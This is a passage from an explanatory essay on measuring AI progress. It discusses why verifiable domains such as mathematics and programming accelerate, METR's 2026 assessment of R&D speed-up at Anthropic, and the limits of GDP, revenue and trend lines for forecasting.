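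Knowing the training method helps most in predicting where progress should speed up. Developers can reward a model automatically only if a computer can check its answers, as it can in mathematics and programming, so progress should be faster there than in, say, writing novels. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML, showed none. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. This pattern fits the explanation, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

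Technical knowledge would have been less useful before September 2024. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models solve more arithmetic problems when they write out their steps, and could reasonably guess that training them to do this well would help. But no one could have predicted from this which month the training would start to work, or that the index would rise about twice as fast.

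### A second acceleration, seen from inside

A more recent case shows how much observers' findings depend on their access to data. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, using internal data and interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

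The acceleration is less clear in publicly released models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, was only slightly above METR's trend at a 50% success rate, and on it or just below at 80%. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that released models alone could show one step up and otherwise unchanged progress, and that the acceleration becomes hard to deny only when unreleased models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if models from all developers are included.

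The recent acceleration in AI progress also has rival explanations. *Over eight months of progress in two*, written about an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores, considers whether the company had used unusually large amounts of computation or had improved its models mainly on its own tests. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that about 80% of the present speed-up comes from researchers using AI in their work, but considers this number very uncertain. It also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later years look fast.

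So even people with months of access could measure the change much more easily than they could explain it.

### Timing, size and mechanism

Measures close to the technology change earlier than GDP. The full version of o1 had clearly broken the old trend by December 2024, but nearly two years later American productivity figures still showed no clear sign of AI. The index is a good way for a forecaster to tell whether AI is improving faster than last year, while GDP is close to useless for this.

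Predicting when AGI will arrive is harder because nobody knows what index score it corresponds to, so the index doesn't meet Yudkowsky's condition for trusting a graph. The trend line may well reach 200 in 2029, but that predicts only test performance. The closer measures also have short records. Epoch found the bend in its trend using 17 data points, and Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that a slope estimated from so few points can produce large errors in a long forecast.

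Test scores don't make it much easier to measure the size of AI's effect on the world. A model with a time horizon of 17 hours might replace a software engineer or only save her some typing, depending on how often its mistakes are expensive. Revenue is a better measure of this effect because customers pay for what is useful to them, but it comes later than the abilities and leaves out anything nobody sells, which might include Kokotajlo's political adviser.

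None of these curves reveals a mechanism. Anthropic let METR publish how much faster its models were improving, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap, so he evidently didn't think they could work it out from the curve.
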